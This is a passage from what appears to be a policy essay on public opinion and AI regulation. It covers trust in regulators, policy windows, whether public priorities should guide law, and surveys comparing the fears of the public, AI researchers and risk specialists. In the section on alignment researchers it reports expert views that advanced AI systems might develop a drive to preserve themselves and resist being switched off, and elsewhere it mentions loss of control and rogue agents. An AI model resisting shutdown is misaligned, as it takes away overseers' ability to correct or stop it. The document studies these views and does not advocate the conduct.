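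Comparisons between countries are also consistent with the claim that people can want regulation from governments they doubt. In a KPMG study reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States, compared with 70% in India and 86% in China. Lundgren and Tallberg later found more support for regulation in Britain and the United States than in India. But both confidence and support were high in China, and four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

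### How the object of distrust may affect the form of law

People who distrust a company doubt what it says about its products. Outside audits and mandatory incident reports address this by giving others access to information the company would prefer to keep private. But regulators have to read the reports and act on them, so these laws should appeal less to people who distrust regulators.

Such people may prefer laws that leave officials less to decide. It is usually easier to see whether a company has broken a ban than whether it has taken reasonable care. A private lawsuit lets an injured person go to court without waiting for an agency to act, and a moratorium stops an activity without requiring an agency to judge each case. Voters who distrust the legislature itself can bypass it with a ballot measure.

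Politicians and campaigners have tried all of these approaches. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed letting people sue AI developers over harmful products. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed a ballot measure on chatbots in California after the governor vetoed a bill it had supported. Distrust evidently does not commit a politician to one form of law. Hawley, for example, also joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before release, which would give officials a great deal of power.

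The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment within Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation. Proposals developed by governments were only about 3 points more likely to be chosen than those developed by technology firms.

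People who distrusted technology firms preferred government proposals more strongly, as the theory predicts, and so did people who trusted their government. Even those with high trust in the firms slightly preferred government proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons, so the results are only suggestive. They indicate that distrust of companies may affect who people want to write the rules, even if it has little effect on whether they want rules.

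The evidence on bans gives this argument less support. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government were more supportive of bans, after adjusting for other views. If distrust of regulators led people to prefer bans, they should have been less supportive. One ban in the survey covered data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. A government would need inspectors to enforce it, so people who distrusted regulators would not necessarily support it. Respondents also gave slowing AI and banning advanced AI almost the same average support, 4.8 and 4.7 out of 7, which suggests that many of them did not distinguish sharply between forms of law.

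Distrust of regulators can also change quickly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. If distrust of regulators determined which laws people wanted, Democrats should have become much more interested in lawsuits and bans. Pew's figures don't show whether they did, but an attitude that depends on who is president is unlikely to produce lasting support for any one kind of law.

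### Whom people trust to regulate AI

When asked to choose an AI regulator, many people prefer one outside both government and industry. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Body | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
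| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of the bodies listed | 17% |

These answers seem to favour outside audits. But in many industries the company chooses and pays its own auditor, which may not be what people mean by independence. Experts would also need someone to enforce their conclusions, usually the government.

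*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports an earlier survey by the research organisation RAND that points in a similar direction. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who did choose an option, more than half picked either a partnership between government and business or a partnership between several countries. The two polls are not directly comparable, because running an AI system is a different job from regulating one. Still, 78% of the RAND respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

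Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, a survey of more than 1,600 people, found that Americans trusted the government twice as much as the AI developer Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. This is compatible with the low confidence in government that Gottfried and colleagues found, because a person can expect a regulator to do a bad job and still prefer it to a company that checks its own work.

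### How a prepared bill gets its chance

Broad support can exist for years without producing a law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied why the American government takes up some issues and ignores others. He described three largely independent processes: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop proposals, and elections and changes in the public mood affect what politicians will support. A proposal has its best chance when these come together for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready before the window opens.

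In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, examined one common way this happens, through "focusing events". These are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland found that hurricanes, by contrast, led to little reform, partly because few organised groups were pressing for better preparation. The effect of a disaster on legislation therefore depends on who already has a bill ready.

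This helps the political-support argument account for the low priority voters give AI. Public distrust of AI companies makes politicians willing to act, and an incident gives them a reason to act soon. Public interest may already be rising. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living, at 61%.

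The kind of incident matters, however. If a teenager dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the obvious response is a chatbot law. The sponsor of a frontier safety bill would have to persuade colleagues that the same carelessness could lead to something much worse. Kingdon thought that success on one subject could spill over to another, as when the car safety law of 1966 made it easier to pass other consumer safety laws. A chatbot law could likewise help a frontier safety bill by getting legislators used to regulating AI companies. But policy windows close once politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and a chatbot law might give them that feeling. AI companies can also prepare for a window, for example by drafting a weak federal law that would override stricter state ones.

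## The argument that public priorities should guide the law

Supporters of the democratic argument reject the test used in both the misdirection and political-support arguments, which is whether a legislature deals with the dangers that specialists rank highest. They accept that specialists know more about how AI systems fail, but deny that this knowledge settles which failures a society should work hardest to prevent, or how much risk it should accept in return for the benefits.

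### What expected harm leaves out

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the study of 30 hazards, argues that experts make value judgements before they calculate anything, because they first have to decide what to count. He gives the example of American coal mining, where fatal accidents between 1950 and 1970 fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per worker. An official could correctly have called the mines safer or more dangerous, depending on the measure. Slovic concludes that whoever defines risk has power over which policy looks best.

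Regulators face the same choice with AI: they could measure a chatbot's danger by deaths per million conversations, which would probably be tiny, or by the number of children who died after using it. On Slovic's view, the public's risk ratings also reflect values that neither figure includes, such as whether people consented to a risk, whether it falls on them fairly and whether they can control it. A patient who agrees to try an experimental AI treatment and a tenant whom a landlord's software wrongly rejects might suffer equally, but many people would think the tenant had the stronger claim to a new law.

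Such values could change the priorities of the legislature with ten units of attention. If the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 200 for chatbots, 100 for fake intimate images and 70 for the pandemic. If citizens decide that harm to people who never used the product should count double, the expected harm rises to 200 for fake images and 140 for the pandemic, and stays at 200 for chatbots. The pandemic's share of attention rises from 1.9 units to 2.6, although no probability has changed. Experts can't look up the correct weight, so supporters of the democratic argument want the public to choose it.

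Sheila Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003) extends this reasoning to risks that nobody can calculate. Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in politics, thinks governments should reconsider the relations among decision-makers, experts and citizens. She proposes that they assess uncertain technologies under the headings of framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For a companion chatbot, officials might ask whether the problem is a faulty product or the loneliness that leads a teenager to use it, which users are most vulnerable, and who profits and who bears the harm. They might also ask what to learn from a user's death, since parents and engineers could draw different lessons.

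Breyer wanted to insulate a small group of officials from politics so that they could set sensible priorities. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Jasanoff argues instead that governments can regain trust by letting more people help decide which questions policy should address. She says that insisting on the authority of science will not restore it.

### Documented injuries before forecasts

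Some researchers who study AI's present harms argue that the law should address documented harms before predicted ones. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied in a joint statement that the letter distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which discusses a survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, makes a milder version of the argument. She wants public discussion to start from the everyday problems that concerned most of the researchers surveyed.

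One reason for this position is practical. When a harm has already happened, legislators can hear from the victims, trace the cause and later check whether their law helped. They can do none of this for a forecast harm, and if it never comes, supporters and critics of the law can both claim that events proved them right. Another reason is fairness. People whom AI has already hurt have a claim on the government now, and a politician can always put off meeting it by pointing to something worse in the future.

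But a documented injury can also lead to a law that covers future products. In 1937 an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. The following year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, including drugs not yet invented. A death linked to a chatbot could similarly lead to testing rules for all powerful models. This route to a safety law works only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from.

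The position may also suit AI developers. Karanam notes that researchers' focus on how people use AI matches recent calls from techno-optimists to regulate its use rather than its development. A law that punishes people who make deepfakes, for instance, may require little of the company whose model they used.

### Experts with something to gain

People who build AI may earn salaries, research grants or reputations from it, while many of the people who bear its risks get none of these. Some supporters of the democratic argument therefore consider AI experts poor judges of whether the risks are acceptable. Much of the public seems to distinguish between experts on similar grounds. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and found that 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use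 AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. However, the centre belongs to a university, so people who trusted universities may have been more likely to reply.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, reach a related conclusion without accusing anyone of self-interest. They found that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the German public did, and gave risk less weight in their overall judgements. They warn that experts whose values differ from the public's could create "Procrustean AI technology", which forces people to fit the system, as Procrustes in Greek myth stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed. For example, an engineer who is comfortable with AI making medical decisions might not think to let patients ask for a human doctor.

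The survey Karanam describes suggests that few AI researchers give the public's role much thought. About 5% named the public's poor understanding of AI as their main worry, and 0.1% named the public's lack of involvement in governing it.

Self-interest explains less of experts' views on AI risk than it may seem to. In Field's small survey, academics were almost as likely as industry staff to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the academics had less money at stake. The same suspicion applies to safety researchers, whose careers depend on others taking the danger seriously. An expert with a conflict of interest may still estimate a risk correctly. These conflicts are a good reason to have independent people check experts' work, but a weaker reason to let the public estimate the risks instead.

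### Catastrophes, future people and the wording of polls

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, which is a serious problem for the view that documented injuries should come first. If the first catastrophe kills a million people, a legislature that waited for it will have acted too late. Experts have no more experience of such a disaster than the public does, but they can study warning signs that few voters will ever read about, such as laboratory tests in which a model misbehaves. That may make them better at estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though it gives them no special right to decide what chance is acceptable.

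Future people would lose a great deal if a catastrophe permanently damaged civilisation, but they have no vote. This is a difficulty for the argument that those who will live with the harms should decide. Supporters can reply that future people did not choose the experts either, and that voters sometimes protect others who cannot vote. Many of the new chatbot laws, for example, protect children. But children have parents who can testify at a hearing, while nobody has such a direct stake in the safety of people who do not yet exist.

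Pollsters can also influence the priorities they are trying to measure, especially when people know as little about a subject as most Germans did about the European Union's AI rules. The Swiss survey shows how much the list of possible answers can matter. When the EPFL AI Center asked how concerned people were about six problems, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, compared with 65% for loss of privacy. When it asked what Swiss AI policy should prioritise, privacy and personal data came first with 36% of all answers, but cybercrime was not one of the options. A minister could use the same survey to justify either a new police unit or a data protection law.

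### What people want after hearing the evidence

Supporters of the democratic argument can partly answer the problem of wording by giving people time and information before asking what they want. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issue in small groups and then survey them again. The best designs also include a control group, because news during those weeks could change people's minds too. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, compared 202 participants from across the United States who deliberated on a Colorado law about automated decisions with a control group of 273 people. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, and its members write recommendations.

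The Swiss survey was the first stage of one such assembly. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva sent the questionnaire to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 177 respondents volunteered to take part. The organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to balance characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views. Over four days in November 2025, the members questioned experts, met two national politicians, picked five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a task force on cybercrime and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In their opening statement, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", they also called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously.

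In a final questionnaire, members reported on average that they had become more favourable to AI, and the change was statistically significant. They still wanted tighter control over it. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change in attitude came from the assembly.

None of the 20 proposals directly addressed catastrophic risk, even though 63% of people in the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members may have considered the danger and put other problems first, or they may have heard little about it. The organisers describe sessions on how AI works, what resources it needs and how governments might regulate it, but none on misalignment. The members also recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the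 recommendation would have been more convincing if the organiser had no stake in AI funding.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a quicker method that reaches far more people but does not let them talk to one another. In the summer of 2025, for *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it gave 1,202 adults briefings and arguments for and against several proposals. Afterwards, 80% wanted mandatory labels on deepfakes, and 79% wanted to require AI that makes important decisions about people, such as in healthcare or banking, to pass a government-run test before use. More than 80% of Republicans and more than 80% of Democrats supported each proposal.

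These respondents had read arguments against regulation and still wanted tests as well as labels. But they did not have to choose between the two, as a busy committee might, and the proposed tests were for bias, security flaws and broken rules rather than catastrophic abilities. A later set of surveys, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), again found agreement between the parties on AI. But the Program for Public Consultation had chosen questions that drew bipartisan support in earlier surveys, so this result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

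Participants in two other deliberations changed their views in the same direction as the Swiss assembly. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025. They were cautious about medical and financial uses but became open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta and Microsoft were among the companies involved. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes an earlier experiment with a control group, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in official decisions as they learned about specific cases.

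Some public distrust may therefore come from unfamiliarity. But these exercises mostly covered ordinary uses of AI, where learning more can be reassuring. A week of briefings on loss of control might well make people more worried.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends assemblies more for questions about values and acceptable risk than for urgent technical diagnosis. The best-known recent American assembly took on a modest question. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent about 40 hours on how the county administration should use AI. An Irish parliamentary committee has called for a national assembly, as reported in Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and researchers in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens'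 assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* want a permanent one for Britain. A national assembly could ask its members what yearly chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for faster medical research.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

People can accept the democratic argument and still want frontier safety laws. Catastrophic AI risk rates poorly on consent, fairness and control because a few companies impose it on everyone else. Even Gebru and her co-authors, who dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse, wanted the law to make developers disclose how they built their systems and answer for what they produce. Incident reports and outside audits would serve some of the same purposes.

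Supporters have more reason to object to who makes which decisions under a frontier AI law. If a company writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk limit, the people with the most to gain decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Supporters would prefer that an elected legislature or public body set the limit, specialists estimate whether a model exceeds it, and independent auditors check the specialists' work.

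The hardest case for someone who holds both views would be an assembly that hears the full evidence on catastrophic risk and still puts deepfakes first. A biosecurity specialist could think the assembly was wrong and keep lobbying for a frontier safety bill, but a supporter of the democratic argument would have to accept the assembly's priorities or concede that some risks are too large for one generation to decide on alone.

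## What the public fears and what experts fear

The misdirection and democratic arguments conflict only if the public and experts fear different things. Surveys suggest their fears do differ, but less than the debate implies. Most Americans share the specialists' worries about malicious use and loss of control. The clearest gap is over jobs, which worry the public much more than they worry AI researchers. The public's views on catastrophe are in some ways closer to those of AI risk specialists than most AI researchers' views are.

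### What Americans worry about

In September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

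People who made that choice may also fear the danger from agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

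Less extreme harms usually worry more people. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll on possible results of the growth of AI. Of those who answered, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, 54% that economic inequality would increase, and 33% that humans would go extinct.

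Democrats fear AI more than Republicans do. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. But the parties differ much less over what they want from government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the 2,140 adults surveyed wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect American workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each aim. A Republican legislator who proposed a law to keep AI under human control would therefore have support from many voters who do not expect a catastrophe.

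Few people expect AI companies to deal with these dangers on their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports another poll in which nearly three in four people said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

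### Where AI researchers disagree with the public

The best direct comparison comes from two Pew Research Center surveys in 2024. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts many of the same questions. They found the experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences.

A companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), compares what worried each group. On jobs, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned, compared with 25% of the experts. The public was also more worried about people losing their connections with one another, by 57% to 37%. But the groups were almost equally worried about inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of experts), and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions.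 A legislature that followed these experts' concerns might therefore still have addressed deepfakes and discrimination.

Experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall (39% vs. 64%), but much more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% vs. 33%). Expert doubts that AI can replace workers therefore don't fully explain the gap over jobs.

A German study suggests that the public and experts disagree partly about how bad job losses would be. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years, then converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (57 compared with 46), and the two groups rated the risk almost equally. But the public rated this outcome as bad (−34),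 while the experts rated it close to neutral (+3).

An engineer who expects to keep a well-paid job may find it easier to see automation as progress. In the American surveys, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

The German public thought AI was somewhat likely to escape human control (18), while the academics thought this somewhat unlikely (−24). Both groups doubted that AI would destroy humanity, but the academics doubted it much more strongly (−76 compared with −20). The academics were more worried than the public about criminal misuse, which they considered both more likely (91 compared with 68) and riskier (78 compared with 68).

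These figures are less precise than they look because each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so an average statement had about 25 expert ratings. Both groups also gave a higher risk rating to an AI that "knows everything about me" than to one that destroys humanity. Few people can think that lost privacy is worse than extinction, so the ratings probably reflect how likely respondents thought each event was, as well as how severe.

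The University College London survey of AI researchers found a pattern similar to the German study's. Few researchers named alignment and control (4%) or existential risk (3%) as their main worry, but the total depends on how the answers are grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted them into 51 categories, including separate ones for advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together, these five categories cover at most about 12% of answers, since one answer could go into several categories. At 12%, they would slightly exceed malicious use, the largest single category. But nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of bad use, such as crime, carelessness or blind trust, so people's use of AI would still be the main concern.

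Researchers' fears also depended on how far they expected AI to advance. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was inevitable. In that group, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, and the abilities of later models may have changed some doubters' minds.

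### How risk specialists rated 24 dangers

AI risk specialists give catastrophe much more weight than the researchers in the London survey did. Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds from September to November 2025, and about four in five of the 272 panellists completed all three.

For each risk they knew about, panellists divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant, for example, up to 99 deaths, and severe harm meant up to a million. A panellist who gave a risk 20 points for minor harm, 30 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic would be giving it a 20% chance of catastrophe. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and taking the weighted average would give a severity of 3.5.

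This is close to what the panel as a whole thought about the most serious risks if governments and companies carried on as usual.

- Dangerous capabilities had a severity of 3.49 and a 21.5% chance of catastrophe.
- Weapons and cyberattacks had a severity of 3.49 and a 21% chance.
- Competition between developers had a severity of 3.49 and a 17% chance.
- Centralised power had a severity of 3.47 and an 18% chance.
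- False information had a severity of 3.44 and a 13% chance.

The severity scores are so close that the order of these five means little. Misalignment was not among them, although the panel put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than that of false information. The misalignment category alone also understates how much the panel worried about misaligned systems, because part of the danger from them falls under dangerous capabilities.

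Like the public in Quinnipiac's poll, the specialists were more worried about people using AI as a weapon than about AI acting against people's wishes, although the categories do not match exactly.

The probabilities deserve more caution than the comparison between risks. Financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe, so a 21% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 21% chance of a million deaths. The panellists also chose to take part and rated only their own areas of expertise, which they may find unusually worrying. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do.

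### Popular fears that specialists share

The panel also considered what would happen if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective steps to reduce each risk. Its estimates fell for every risk, but it still gave five of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These were dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), centralised power (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The estimate for misalignment fell to 9%.

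Some specialists share voters' worries about lost jobs and the electricity that data centres use. One panellist argued that AI could worsen inequality by destroying jobs while enriching those who own AI systems. Another expected large models to keep using more energy and straining resources.

This does not show that unemployment is a bigger danger than misalignment. Only 34 panellists had the expertise to rate environmental harm and 66 to rate inequality and unemployment, compared with 125 for misalignment. People who specialise in a danger may overrate it, and differences of two or three points between such small groups are weak evidence. Saeri and colleagues also described the practical steps only briefly, so one panellist may have imagined a carbon tax and another a voluntary pledge. Still, it is hard to call the public's fear of job losses a mistake when specialists in the subject see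 a real chance of disaster.

The specialists look even more like the public in a second set of answers. At the end of the survey, all panellists chose the three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had relevant expertise. Only 27% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, and 24% chose centralised power. About 22% chose each of disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities.

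The largest mismatch was over overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the panel's main concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest two explanations. Specialists may be influenced by harms that come easily to mind when they think outside their own fields, or they may care about something the severity scale did not measure. The first would mean that experts share the weakness that proponents of the misdirection argument see in voters. The second would support the democratic argument, because even specialists would think priorities should depend on more than severity.

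### What alignment researchers fear

Alignment researchers' views are harder to describe because Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers. They disagreed most strikingly with other experts about whether people would always be able to switch off a badly behaved AI system. On a five-point scale of agreement, the safety researchers averaged 1.3, compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for industry staff.

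The groups were much closer on whether advanced AI systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, with safety researchers averaging 3.7 and each of the other groups about 3.4. Many experts outside the field therefore seem to accept that an AI system might resist being switched off but are less sure that it would succeed. That disagreement matters for lawmakers. An incident report and a quick response may be enough if switching a system off always works, but if it can fail, a law has to apply before the system is running.

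Concern about catastrophe extended well beyond the safety researchers. Across Field's whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who also thought those risks were overstated. These views are compatible if, for example, a person thinks the danger is real but public warnings exaggerate it.

The survey did not ask people to rank misalignment against pandemics, job losses or concentrated power. The study by Saeri and colleagues had a larger group of 125 panellists with expertise in misalignment, but they came from a range of backgrounds, including policy, and many were probably not alignment researchers. Neither study can establish which risks alignment researchers consider most serious. Their published work makes it clear that they worry about misalignment and loss of control, but surveys cannot yet show how many of them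 would put these ahead of, say, an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Fears by group

The table collects the results for the three groups with enough respondents. The columns measure different things, so percentages can be compared within a column but not across a row. For example, 65% in the public column and 7% in the next do not mean that the public is nine times as worried about jobs.

| Risk | American public: share who worry or see a high risk | AI researchers: share who named it as their main worry | AI risk specialists: chance of catastrophe within five years, with practical steps |
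|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, weapons and other malicious use | 73% (hacking only) | 11% | 12% |
| False information | 66% | 9% | 5–10% |
| Lost jobs | 65% | 7% | 11% (with inequality) |
| Loss of control or misalignment | 62% | 4% | 9% |
| Inequality or concentrated power | 54% (inequality only) | 4% (power only) | 11% (power only) |
| Human extinction | 33% | 3% | Not a separate category |
| Environmental harm | No comparable figure | 1% | 12% |

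Most of the figures for the public come from the poll that ABC News reported in October 2026. The exceptions are the figure for false information, which comes from the 2024 survey by McClain and colleagues, and the one for loss of control, which comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The researchers' answers come from the 2024 London survey, and the specialists' from the panel of late 2025. The researchers answered before several of the events that may have influenced the other two groups.

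Malicious use is at or near the top of every column. A law that made it harder to use AI for cyberattacks would therefore address a leading fear of all three groups. Extinction ranks low for both the public and AI researchers, though a third of the public still sees a high risk of it.

### Why different questions give different answers

In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could potentially threaten humanity. In another poll, taken within about three weeks of that one, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The difference probably comes from the questions rather than a large change in public opinion, since people can be concerned about a threat without thinking the risk is high.

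A voter who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction might tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because even a small chance of extinction is serious. She might not tell ABC that the risk is high, and she would not be among the 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely. If a pollster asked for her two most important political issues, she might choose prices and health care. Opposing campaigners could use her answers as evidence either that voters fear extinction or that they do not care about it, depending on which question they cited.

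Those were all closed questions, which give people a set of answers to choose from. Open questions let people answer in their own words, which can change the results a great deal. The London survey used both kinds with the same AI researchers. When they chose from a list of harms, the use of data without consent was among the three most common answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them to write down their biggest worry, 4% mentioned privacy and 1% mentioned the data that companies use to train AI systems.

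Some of this difference arises because people could name only one worry in the open question but could choose several harms from the list. A list also reminds people of harms they would not have thought of unprompted. An open question shows what is already on people's minds, but if it allows only one answer, it can miss a serious concern that ranks second.

A senator can learn more about whether voters will demand a frontier safety law from open questions, or from questions that make people choose between issues, and more about whether voters would object to one from closed questions. Supporters of the misdirection argument tend to rely on the first kind of evidence, while supporters of the political-support argument rely on the second, so both can cite accurate polls.

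### Whether one fear crowds out another

People have limited time to think about AI, so warnings about extinction might make them worry less about present harms. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made a similar complaint about the 2023 open letter. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

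Researchers showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, then measured their concern about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

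This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI risks. It also fits the survey that Labow describes, in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI and about as many wanted it to protect workers. But months of news coverage might affect opinion differently than reading a few headlines does.

The experiments also test the misdirection argument only indirectly, because it makes the opposite claim, that attention to present harms leaves too little for catastrophe. That argument is mainly about legislators, whose time is limited. Voters can worry about both deepfakes and losing control of AI, but a committee may have time for a hearing on only one of them.

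### How AI ranks against other issues

Worry about AI grew several years before AI became an important political issue. According to McClain and colleagues, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to roughly half in 2023, and was still 51% in 2024. The steep rise in salience that Navigator Research recorded came only in the second half of 2026.

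Pessimism grew more on some questions than on others during that period. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March 2026. 商傳媒 reports that opposition to the government using AI to choose targets for military strikes grew from 49% of voters in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. The AI incidents of 2026 may have made AI seem more like a national problem without much changing what people expected for their own lives. That would explain how the issue's salience could rise so quickly when general worry had been high for years.

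In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters named AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large companies and 60% for illegal immigration. The question was only about threats to workers, so a voter could name AI and still care more about immigration for other reasons. On Navigator's broader measure of national priorities, AI ranked far behind inflation and the cost of living.

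Some people who take AI risk seriously think this ranking is reasonable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' main concern. If he is right, the low ranking does not show that voters have misunderstood the danger. They may expect the government to manage a serious risk without basing their vote on it, as most do with aircraft safety.

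Voters may also see little to gain from basing their vote on AI. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to handle AI better and 21% trusted the Republican Party, while 39% said neither could do a good job. Someone who fears AI but trusts neither party to handle it has no obvious way to express that fear by voting, so polls about vote choice may understate how much people care about AI.

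A party that earned more trust on AI could change this. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules for AI. In the poll, 57%, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans, so a candidate from either party could campaign for it without opposing most of their own voters.

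## Laws on deepfakes, chatbots and data centres, and the few on jobs

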